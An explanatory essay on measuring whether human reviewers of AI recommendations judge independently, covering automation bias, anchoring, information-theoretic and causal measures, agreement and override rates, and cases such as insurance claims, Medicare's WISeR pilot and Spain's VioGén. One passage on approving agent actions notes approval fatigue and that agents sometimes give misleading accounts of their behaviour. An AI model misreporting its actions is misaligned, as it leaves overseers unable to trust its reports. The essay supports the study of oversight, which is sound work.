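# Measuring whether a human reviewer's judgment is independent of an AI's recommendation

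## What does it mean to review an AI recommendation independently?

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system recommends an answer to a case, and a human reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Insurers, hospitals and immigration offices work this way, as do programmers whose AI agents ask permission before acting. An organisation that pays for review usually expects the reviewer to catch mistakes, which she can do only if she sometimes disagrees with the system when it is wrong. It is hard to tell from outside whether she does, partly because people mean several different things by an independent judgment.

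Reviewing single cases is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate activity by people who monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. The paper divides oversight into layers. A person who reviews recommendations does real-time oversight, which means halting, changing or overriding single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Developers do systemic oversight when they watch for declining accuracy over many cases and retrain the system, and officers do compliance oversight when they enforce regulations and contracts. To intervene in real time, a reviewer needs to understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have the control to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility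 without the power to intervene.

### One review, step by step

Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, half of which deserve payment. The system is wrong on 100 claims. It recommends refusing 50 that deserve payment and paying 50 that do not. A reviewer who had not seen the recommendations would be right on 80% of any group of claims. These numbers are invented and simplified, since real reviewers find some claims much harder than others, but they make it possible to work out what a given measure would detect.

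A single review of an insurance claim begins with a case file containing the policy, the claimant's account, a repair invoice and some photographs. The AI system recommends "pay" or "refuse", perhaps with a reason or a confidence figure. The reviewer sees the file and the recommendation on the same screen, and may or may not check the invoice against the policy before she accepts or rejects the recommendation. The software then logs the review, typically recording the claim number, the recommendation, her decision, her user name and the time. Such an entry doesn't show what she read or what she would have thought without the recommendation.

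Some organisations ask for more, but not equally for acceptances and rejections. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next action for an official to consider in a case. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, a campaign group's account of documents it obtained under freedom of information law, officials must explain a rejection but need not explain an acceptance. The group fears that officials with backlogs will accept recommendations because it is easier. Lawyers it quotes say that officials do sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reproduces the Home Office's own account, which says that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting, that the department encourages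 them to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that the tool applies rules and "is not trained". Both accounts can be true, because an office without targets can still make accepting easier than rejecting. Its records will then contain reasons only for rejections.

Organisations also choose which cases reach a reviewer. In January 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies may use AI to screen requests for advance approval of certain procedures. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal. If the insurer in the example reviewed only refusals, its reviewer would see 500 claims, 50 of them wrongly marked for refusal, and nobody would check the 50 mistaken payments. Reviewing only refusals may be sensible where a wrongful refusal deprives a patient of treatment,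 but any measure of the reviewer's independence would then cover only half of the system's output.

When the reviewer sees the recommendation also matters. If she sees it together with the case, nobody learns what she would have thought without it. The insurer could instead have her study the file and record a first judgment before seeing the recommendation, then let her revise it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that deciding first reduces overreliance, though people prefer and trust designs that don't require this effort.

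Even a judgment that a reviewer makes before seeing the AI's recommendation may differ from the one she would reach alone. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss clinicians who read mammograms with a tool that marks suspicious areas. They conjecture that a clinician who knows she will see the marks may be less cautious when she first looks, and may put off deciding on a borderline case until she has seen them.

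Approving an AI agent's action is a different task. An agent carries out a job in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and stops at some of them to ask for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who answers is usually also the user, who wants the job finished, and that repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Often the reviewer has no separate case file and must judge the action from the agent's own plan, stated reasons and reported results, even though agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their behaviour.

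### Automation bias, anchoring and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The phrase comes from a study of pilots in simulated flight by Mosier and colleagues. It covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite better evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The claims reviewer makes a commission error when she refuses a valid claim because the system recommended refusal, and an omission error when she overlooks a forged invoice that the fraud check did not mark.

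*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks with 100 events to respond to. One group had an automated aid that prompted them, but it failed to do so for six events and gave wrong directives for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the experimenter had told them that the aid could err and that their other instruments were always accurate. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain this well, because the students estimated on average that about 82% of its directives were accurate, when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still responded correctly to more events overall, with an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68 for the unaided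 group.

So in one experiment, the aid changed what people did, apparently made them less vigilant, and improved the total result. These findings answer three separate questions: whether a recommendation changed the decision, whether the reviewer did any checking, and whether the final decision was better. It is easy to mistake evidence on one for an answer to another.

These were undergraduates doing a simplified task, and the aid was not what we would now call AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, interface and accountability. Laziness is not the only cause. In the mammography research, some readers did worse on some cases with the tool, and this could happen even when they said they mistrusted it. One explanation, suggested by Alberdi and colleagues,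 is that a sensitive tool also marks many harmless areas, and explaining those away takes time and attention that the reader needs for her own search.

Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on a later judgment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final estimates as the expert's own earlier one. Wrong AI estimates led experts to overturn their initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

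Rubber-stamping means accepting recommendations without examining the case, whereas an anchored reviewer may have studied the case carefully. Rubber-stamping need not distort a reviewer's judgment, because she may not have formed one. A reviewer who has to clear 1,000 claims in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, and she may know that she isn't reading them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that throughput degrades case-by-case review in this way, and Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, has argued that human oversight policies for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. On that view, the fault lies largely with the institution, and training individuals to resist bias would not correct it.

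### Four senses of independence

A usable statistical definition of independence has to take the correct answer into account. In the ordinary statistical sense, a reviewer is independent if knowing the system's recommendations would not help anyone predict her decisions. But the claims reviewer would fail this test even if she never saw a recommendation. She and the system would both be right on 720 claims and both wrong on 20, so they would agree on 740, whereas unrelated decisions would agree on about 500. She and the system would agree more often than that because both are fairly good at judging claims.

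Causal independence means that the reviewer would have reached the same decision had the recommendation been different or absent. The sealed room guarantees this for the woman inside it. For a reviewer at an ordinary screen, nobody can observe it directly on a single claim, because she saw one recommendation and we can't see what she would have decided with a different one or none.

Error independence means that the reviewer is no more likely to err on the cases the AI gets wrong than on comparable cases. The two can make the same mistake even when neither influences the other. A well-forged invoice, for instance, may deceive both the system and a reviewer who never sees its recommendation. That reviewer is causally independent but still misses the system's error on that claim. The insurance example assumes error independence, since the reviewer working alone is right on 80% of any group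 of claims, including the 100 that the system gets wrong, but an actual insurer has no such guarantee.

Procedural independence means that the reviewer looks at evidence of her own, has her own reasons and has the authority to disagree. This sense is needed because a reviewer who decides every claim by tossing a coin is independent in the statistical, causal and error senses without reviewing anything. Her decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, they would be the same whatever the system proposed, and they are wrong half the time on every type of claim. Conversely, a conscientious reviewer can open every file, write out her reasons and be free to disagree, yet still drift towards the system's answer.

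*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes between a reviewer's independence from the machine and their organisational independence from the people who built it. It treats the first as a property of the person and machine as a pair, which erodes with exposure. Engineers already have a standard for the second, IEEE 1012. WISeR gives reason to worry about organisational independence, because the companies that handle the reviews can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. But moving the reviewers to a disinterested employer would not by itself make them read the files. Clinicians can copy the AI's recommendations or overrule them whether or not their employer has a stake in the result.

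### Why the log does not settle the matter

Suppose the insurer's log shows 1,000 recommendations and 1,000 acceptances. The reviewer could have produced that record without opening a file, or she could have read every file and formed her own view before deciding. Suppose she read them all, and her view matches the recommendation on 740 claims and conflicts with it on 260. She knows from past audits that the system is right 90% of the time and that she is right 80% of the time. The system is right in 180 of the 260 conflicts, and she is right in the other 80. Unless something in the files helps her identify those 80, her best policy is to accept every recommendation. She then logs the same 1,000 acceptances and lets through the same 100 errors as a reviewer who never opened a file.

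The careful reviewer did the checking and the copyist did not, but neither is causally independent of the AI, because each would have decided differently if the recommendations had been different. An organisation cannot tell them apart from a record of recommendations and final decisions. Even a reviewer who never defers to the system will have a record much like the copyist's if she and the system are both accurate. If each were right on 99% of claims and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 98% of claims. The organisation therefore has to collect more evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, among other things, documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements.

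### Who wants a measure

Deployers, the organisations that run these systems, would use a measure of independence to decide whether the review step is worth its cost and whether to change reviewers' screens, caseloads or training. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment", and wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it.

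An outside auditor checks whether the review happened as the deployer describes it. CMS audits WISeR determinations against Medicare's coverage criteria, which tests whether the decisions were right. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a different complaint from critics of the pilot, who say that clinicians with heavy workloads frequently defer to the AI, so a licensed clinician's final decision is not enough of a safeguard. A high rate of correct determinations would not answer that complaint, because a clinician who simply copied an accurate system's recommendations would also score well.

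Regulators have to judge whether a person really made a decision or only formally did. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, challenges the Home Office's processing of personal data through IPIC and a second tool. A regulator judging such a case would want to know whether officials weigh the recommendations or merely approve them, and the existence of a reject button is weak evidence that they weigh them.

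Researchers need a measure that means the same thing across tasks so that they can compare review designs, such as having reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation or showing them the recommendation with the case. They have an advantage over the insurer because they can choose experimental cases whose correct answers they already know, whereas an insurer may never find out that it wrongly refused a claim.

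## How can independence be defined as a quantity, and is more of it better?

Let Y be the system's recommendation on a claim, X the reviewer's final decision and T the correct answer, each either "pay" or "refuse". The insurer's log contains X and Y, but the insurer learns T only by auditing the claim. Researchers have proposed measures of independence that use different parts of this information, and the same reviewer can score as highly independent on one and highly dependent on another.

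### How predictable are the reviewer's decisions?

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted to measure how much a person contributes when she shares a task with an automated system. Their main example was a weapon that identifies targets and involves an operator before it fires. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

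H(X|Y) / H(X)

They call this "responsibility", in the sense of causal contribution rather than blame. H stands for entropy, which measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about something before we find it out. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to zero, because we can guess the result. H(X) is our uncertainty about the reviewer's decision when we know nothing about the claim, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the system's recommendation. The score is 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict her decision at all, and 0 if it lets us predict her decision with certainty.

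For a decision that goes one way with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Take the reviewer who is right on 80% of claims and whose errors are unrelated to the system's. She pays half of all claims, so H(X) is 1 bit. She agrees with the system on 74% of claims, so once we know that it recommended payment we expect her to pay with probability 0.74. The entropy of a 74/26 split is about 0.83 bits, and her score is therefore 0.83. (The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both decisions together less the uncertainty about the recommendation, which here is 1.83 − 1.)

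But this reviewer never saw a recommendation, and her score is below 1 only because she and the AI both tend to be right. Philosophers who study juries know this problem well. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* that when one competent juror thinks a defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to think so too, even if the two have never spoken.

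This problem gets worse as the reviewer and the system become more accurate. If each were right on 98.5% of claims, with unrelated errors, they would agree on 97% of claims and the reviewer would score about 0.19. Our 80% reviewer would have the same agreement rate and score if she copied the system on about 88% of claims, chosen at random, and judged the rest alone. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a reviewer who is entirely uninfluenced from one who hardly uses her own judgment.

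A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0. This is a real merit of the measure, since such a contrarian depends on the system just as completely as a copyist does, and anyone who equated independence with a high override rate would get her badly wrong. The coin-tosser from the previous section, on the other hand, gets a perfect 1. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that whatever unpredictability remains after we know the machine's output comes from the person, and it counts all of it as her contribution, so a careless slip raises the score as much as an insight does. (For a reviewer who pays every claim, H(X) is zero and the score is undefined.)

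The score is also a long-run average. It assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over the period, and Douer and Meyer advise caution where learning or fatigue changes how much the person does. If an insurer pooled a reviewer's decisions from Monday mornings and Friday afternoons, the score might not describe her work at either time.

### Dependence that remains once the right answer is known

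An obvious repair is to compare the reviewer and the system only among claims with the same correct answer. The statistic that does this is conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|T) = H(X|T) − H(X|Y,T)

Conditional mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which learning the recommendation reduces our uncertainty about the reviewer's decision when we already know the correct decision. Of the 500 claims that deserve payment, the system recommends paying 450 and refusing 50. The reviewer who works alone pays 360 of the 450 and 40 of the 50, which is 80% of each group. Knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict her decision, and the same holds among the claims that deserve refusal, so her conditional mutual information is zero. A reviewer who always copies the recommendation pays all of the 450 and none of the 50, and her conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits, the maximum possible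 with this system.

Dietrich and Spiekermann call the zero case "state-conditional independence". The classical jury theorem, which assumes it, is that the majority verdict of a large enough group of better-than-chance jurors is almost certainly right. They also show that this assumption easily fails. If jurors are more lenient on sunny days, then even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunshine, and so of how the others vote. The jurors don't influence each other, but their votes have a common cause besides the truth.

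The forged invoice has this effect on claims. A reviewer who never sees a recommendation might still be right on 80% of claims overall but often fall for the same forgeries as the system, so that she is right on only 40 of the 100 claims it gets wrong. Her conditional mutual information would be 0.06 bits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI models that write and check software, expresses such overlap as a covariance, the extra share of errors that both parties miss because the same cases are hard for both. If their errors were unrelated, the reviewer and the system would both be wrong on 2% of claims (10% of 20%). Here they are both wrong on 6%, so the covariance is four percentage points.

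So a positive value can come from copying or from shared blind spots. The insurer has reason to worry about either, but hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has decided would stop only the copying. The reviewer and the AI would still miss the same forgeries.

A value of zero can also mislead. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that conditional mutual information is zero when the supposed influence is a perfect copy of the variable held fixed. If the system were always right, its recommendation Y would always equal the truth T, so once we knew T, Y would add no information about the reviewer's decisions. A reviewer who always copied the system would then have a value of zero. Her value would be 0.08 bits if the system were right on 99% of claims, and 0.47 bits if it were right on 90%. The measure is therefore least sensitive to copying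 when the system is very accurate, which is also when reviewers are most tempted to copy.

### The effect of changing the recommendation

The direct translation of causal independence into a formula is the average causal effect, which Janzing and colleagues describe among the existing measures of causal strength. Writing 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", it is

P(X=1 | do(Y=1)) − P(X=1 | do(Y=0))

The word "do" means that the recommendation is set rather than just observed. P(X=1 | Y=1) is the share of claims that the reviewer pays among those the system recommended paying. P(X=1 | do(Y=1)) is the share she would pay if someone made the screen show "pay" on every claim, whatever the system had concluded. These shares differ when a common cause drives both the recommendation and the decision. The reviewer who works alone pays 74% of the claims that the system recommends paying and 26% of those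 it recommends refusing, a difference of 48 percentage points, but changing the recommendations would not change her decisions, so the causal effect is zero. The effect is 1 for the copyist, −1 for the contrarian, and 0.88 for the reviewer who copies on 88% of claims.

In general, the effect equals the share of claims on which her decision follows the recommendation minus the share on which she reverses it. This subtraction is a weakness because opposite effects can cancel. If a reviewer copied the AI on every small claim and contradicted it on every large one, and there were equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero even though the recommendation determined every decision. Janzing and colleagues use the same pattern to rule out the average effect as a general measure of causal strength. Their alternative compares the original causal system with one in which the link between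 the two variables is cut, and it detects effects that cancel. An insurer could more simply calculate the effect separately for different kinds of claim, if it suspected which kinds to separate.

This definition can be used without knowing the correct answer, which is a considerable practical advantage. But someone has to vary what reviewers see on comparable claims, or find cases where it varied by accident.

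The table sets six imaginary reviewers side by side. All the figures follow from the insurance example.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Responsibility score | Conditional mutual information (bits) | Causal effect | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, unrelated errors | 74% | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Works alone, shares blind spots | 82% | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0 | 80% |
| Copies on 88% of claims, judges the rest | 97% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 89% |
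| Always copies | 100% | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 90% |
| Always reverses | 0% | 0 | 0.47 | −1 | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The causal effect is the right definition for determining whether a recommendation changed a decision. The other two are at best substitutes when nobody can run the experiment. Conditional mutual information is closer to what an organisation needs if it wants to know whether two checks fail together. No column shows whether the reviewer opened the file. The coin-tosser has the best possible value on all three measures of independence but gets half the claims wrong, which is a first reason not to maximise any of them.

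### How independent were people in the laboratory?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared their score with how people behave. In the first experiment, 60 students played factory quality inspectors and judged whether a rectangle on a screen was an intact or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A small square turned red or green to show how an automated system had classified the same item. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They did 100 trials with a poor system and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 of each were practice.

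The experimenters controlled how good everyone was. They expressed ability as sensitivity, the distance between the averages for intact and defective items measured in standard deviations. A system with a sensitivity of 1.0 classified 69% of items correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 classified 87% correctly. Half the students got rectangles that they could tell apart with a sensitivity of 1.0, and half got the easier kind, at 2.3. Douer and Meyer then calculated the responsibility score of an ideal inspector, who knows exactly how reliable she and the system are and combines the two sources perfectly, and compared it with the students' scores. (The preprint's expanded formula subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y); the definition itself is the one above.)

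| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best possible combined sensitivity | Achieved combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The second row matters most for our question because it shows a person reviewing a system that is much better than she is. The students contributed 46%, compared with 12% for an ideal inspector. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and press whichever button matched the coloured square.

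Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. An inspector who trusts the system should require a much longer rectangle to call an item defective when the light is green than when it is red. The ideal gap between those two thresholds was 3.9 standard deviations, but the students' averaged 2.0. This is decent evidence that the students gave the system too little weight, although some of the excess responsibility may be inconsistency, which the score also counts as a human contribution.

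The second experiment shows that the right amount of independence depends on the kind of errors a system makes as well as on how many. Thirty students, all with a poor sensitivity of 1.0, worked with two systems that both had a sensitivity of 2.3. One used the threshold that suited the students' scoring rules. The other raised the alarm far too readily, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones, so a red light was right only about half the time. With the well-matched system, the ideal responsibility was again 12% and the students' was 43%, close to the 46% in the first experiment. With the other system, the ideal rose to 73% and the students' to 85%. An insurer whose system refuses claims too readily should likewise want reviewers to contribute more on refusals, even if the system is better than they are at telling good claims from bad.

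Across the six conditions, the average measured scores correlate with the ideal ones at 0.98, which means that they rise and fall together but not that they are close. In the two conditions where a weak inspector used a strong, well-matched system, the students' scores were more than 30 percentage points away from the ideal. The students were also mostly engineering undergraduates who learned after every trial whether they had been right. A claims reviewer seldom gets such feedback and may not err in the same direction. Pilots and pathologists in earlier studies made the opposite mistake, automation bias, by relying too much on the system.

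### Is more independence better?

On accuracy alone, the insurer should want its reviewer to copy the AI, since copying gets 90% of claims right and independent judgment gets 80%. Douer and Meyer's theory implies more generally that the ideal human share falls as the system improves, as long as the person and the system have similar aims. In their main worked case, the share drops below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double the person's.

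The exception is a reviewer who can tell which recommendations to doubt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines a court task in which reviewers check whether a claim meets a list of requirements when the defendant has not responded. People working without help did worse than the AI tool on every requirement. People working with it adopted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they did better than the tool alone on most requirements. Shielding these reviewers from the AI's recommendations would have made them more independent but less accurate.

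Whether a reviewer can do this depends on what she knows that the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead analyses what an AI adds to a person, which it attributes to two factors, the amount of new information in the AI's advice and the person's skill in using it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the first factor using a fixed pool of cues, such as the invoice, the photographs and the claimant's history. If the AI draws its cues at random from that pool, the person will already have, on average, the same share of the AI's cues as she has of the whole pool, however capable the AI becomes. If she has 30% of all the cues, for example, she will already have about 30% of the AI's.

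The same arithmetic is less favorable when the person checks the AI. The share of her cues that the AI already has equals the AI's coverage, which does grow. If the system has 90% of the cues, only about a tenth of what she knows is new. In practice, neither party samples at random, and a reviewer who can telephone a claimant has a source of information outside the system's pool. Giving her such a source seems a more promising way to make her useful than telling her to think for herself about a file the system has already processed.

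A good reply to the case for copying is that the insurer needn't use an independent judgment as the final decision. Suppose the reviewer records a first judgment on each claim, and the insurer sends the 260 claims on which she and the system differ to a senior assessor. These include 80 of the system's 100 errors. If the assessor got all 260 right, the only remaining errors would be the 20 claims on which both the reviewer and the system were wrong, and overall accuracy would rise to 98%. The scheme beats copying as long as the assessor is right on more than 69% of the disputed claims, which is how often the system is right on them. The reviewer who tends to err on the same claims as the system is much less useful here, because her 180 disagreements with it include only 40 of its errors.

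Independence also protects against changes in the system. If an update raised the system's error rate from 10% to 30%, the copyist's accuracy would fall to 70%, but her agreement rate would stay at 100%, so no one could detect the problem from the log. The independent reviewer would still be right on 80% of claims. Her agreement with the system would drop from 74% to 62%, and someone monitoring that figure could investigate within days.

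Counting all errors equally may also be wrong. Compared with copying, independent judgment removes 80 of the system's errors and adds 180 of the reviewer's own, so it is worth having if a system error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a reviewer error. That is plausible when the system's errors are systematic. A forger who finds an invoice template that the system accepts can keep using it, and a system that misreads one hospital's paperwork will refuse that hospital's patients every time, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes are more or less random.

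The case for more independence is weaker than it looks when errors are costly but very rare. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory in Israel where a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty and an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Roughly one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking inside costs 750 in lost production. Operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right 90% of the time. Even so, when an operator believes after an alert that the tank is full, the chance that she is right is only about 0.2%, so the cheapest policy is to flush every time, and her responsibility score is zero. For checking to be worthwhile when she believes the tank is full, flushing a full tank would have to cost about 333,000 shekels.

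A check also doesn't have to be human to be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a differently built model or a fixed rule-based program can supply independence for the kinds of fault it covers. A program that compares invoice totals with policy limits will never defer to the AI system out of fatigue. The paper reserves for people authority over what the system is supposed to achieve, the power to halt it, and accountability.

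Accountability may be the strongest reason to want an independent reviewer, but it can conflict with the calculation of the best policy. Douer and colleagues described a mishap to five people with different jobs at the cheese factory. In the story, an operator obeys a false alert on a busy morning and ruins 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked thought that obeying was mostly correct, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all blamed the operator in the story. Five people are too few to generalize from, and Douer and colleagues consider the blame unjustified because obeying was the best policy. But the critics had a point. The supervisor in the story had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and they said the operator should have asked him. The calculation included only flushing or a 15-minute inspection. On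 the figures above, a phone call costing less than about 11 shekels would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes measures of a person's responsibility for a single past event, which an average over many decisions can't provide. One measure compares what the person should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she would have believed from the system's information alone and from her own alone. Suppose the system recommends paying a claim, but the reviewer's own reading of the file points to refusal. The system's reliability alone implies a 90% chance that the claim is valid, her reading alone implies 20%, and the two together imply 69%. The combined figure is closer to the system's, so her share of responsibility is below one half. A second measure rates how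 reasonable her action was given the combined belief. By that measure, paying was reasonable even if the claim later proves fraudulent.

This is a fairer basis for blame than the outcome, but it assumes that she combined the evidence perfectly. It also requires knowing what her own evidence implied without the recommendation, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

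## What do agreement and override rates show?

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share in which it doesn't. If she accepts 970 of 1,000 recommendations, her agreement rate is 97% and her override rate is 3%. Both rates are easy to calculate from an ordinary log because nobody has to find out which decisions were right. But we can't infer much about her independence from them unless we also know how often the system is wrong.

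### How much agreement to expect without copying

Let h be the reviewer's accuracy when she works alone and a the system's accuracy. In a yes-or-no decision, the two agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on a share ha of cases and both wrong on a share (1 − h)(1 − a), so the expected agreement rate is

ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

For the claims reviewer, this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A higher agreement rate needs an explanation, which may be something other than the reviewer copying the AI.

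Agreement might be higher because the reviewer and the system share blind spots, which is likely if she learned her job from the same past decisions that developers used to train the system. If the covariance of their errors is c, they are both wrong on an extra share c of cases, compared with independent errors. If each is as accurate as before, they are also both right on an extra share c, so agreement rises by 2c. This is why the reviewer who fell for the same forgeries as the system agreed with it on 82% of claims.

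Without influence, the agreement rate can't exceed 1 − |h − a|, where h is the reviewer's accuracy when she decides alone and a is the system's accuracy. If she is right on 80% of claims and the system is right on 90%, they can both be right on at most 80% and both be wrong on at most 10%, so they can agree on at most 90%. If the insurer knew both accuracies, a 97% agreement rate would prove that she was no longer deciding as she would alone. But insurers rarely know h, because they would have to give reviewers claims without recommendations to measure it.

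The formula also assumes two options. With three or more, the reviewer and the system can both be wrong and still disagree, so expected agreement is lower.

### How much copying does 97% agreement imply?

Suppose that on a share q of claims the reviewer copies the recommendation, and on the rest she judges alone. She agrees with the system on all the copied claims and on 74% of the others, so

0.97 = q + (1 − q) × 0.74

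and q is 0.23/0.26, or about 88%. This is where the partial copyist of the previous section came from.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, all doubtful. It assumes that her accuracy and the system's are known, that their errors are unrelated, and that the claims she copies are no different from the claims she judges. It also assumes that she either copies or ignores the recommendation, although an anchored reviewer does something in between. If she were right on 95% of claims when working alone, the expected agreement would be 86% and the implied copying would fall to 79%. If she and the system were each right on 98.5%, the implied copying would fall to roughly zero.

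The last assumption matters most, because a sensible reviewer doesn't choose at random when to trust her own judgment. She might read every file, accept the recommendation whenever she is unsure, and override it only when she finds something decisive, such as an invoice dated before the policy began. If she overrode 30 claims in 1,000, all 30 overrides could be right. The model's part-time copyist would judge about 115 claims alone and also override 30, but only about nine of those overrides would be right. The two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but an insurer could tell them apart by having a senior assessor re-examine each reviewer's 30 overrides, which is far less work than auditing all 1,000 claims.

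### A bound that doesn't depend on the reviewer

One inference needs no assumption about her skill or how she works. She can only correct an error by overriding it, so the number of errors she corrects can't exceed the number of recommendations she overrides. If the system is wrong on a share e of cases and she overrides a share o, then

accepted errors ≥ e − o

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer overrides it in 3%, at least 7% of all decisions repeat an AI error. In 1,000 decisions, she can catch at most 30 of the AI's 100 errors, and she catches that many only if every override is right. These limits hold regardless of her skill, effort, or fear of her manager.

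Similarly, if she overrides more often than the system errs, at least o − e of all decisions are overrides of correct recommendations. The reviewer who works alone overrides the system on 26% of claims, but the system is wrong on only 10%, so at least 16% of her decisions must be mistaken overrides (the actual figure is 18%). In a yes-or-no task, the share of wrong final decisions is therefore at least the gap between the error rate and the override rate. It can be much larger. If all 30 overrides in the 97% case were mistaken, 13% of the final decisions would be wrong.

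To use the bound, an organisation has to estimate e by auditing the same kind of cases the reviewer sees. An audit of 100 claims that found 10 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%, so the minimum rate of accepted errors would be between about 2% and 15%. The bound fails if the reviewer corrects errors in ways the log doesn't count as overrides. It also doesn't show that the reviewer is copying the system, since a reviewer with the same blind spots would accept its errors too.

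### Police, job centres and coding agents

When a woman reports a man for violence, police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer marks each item on a list of indicators as present or absent, a formula converts the answers into one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, states in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that an external audit found officers followed the system in 95% of cases. The EDPS adds that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether officers use their own judgment.

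Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the 95% figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data and did not measure the rate itself. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes the figure to a 2014 study. In one passage, Eticas changes 95% of cases to 95% of officers, which is a different claim. If 95% of officers never changed a score and the other 5% changed many, a few officers would be judging independently and the rest might be copying the system. A 95% rate across cases could also mean that every officer changed one score in 20. The figure is more than a decade old, and the Interior Ministry has since adopted a new police protocol in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

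According to Eticas, officers can raise the computed risk level but can't lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high therefore appears in the record as agreeing with it, so the 95% agreement rate would overstate how often officers share the system's assessment.

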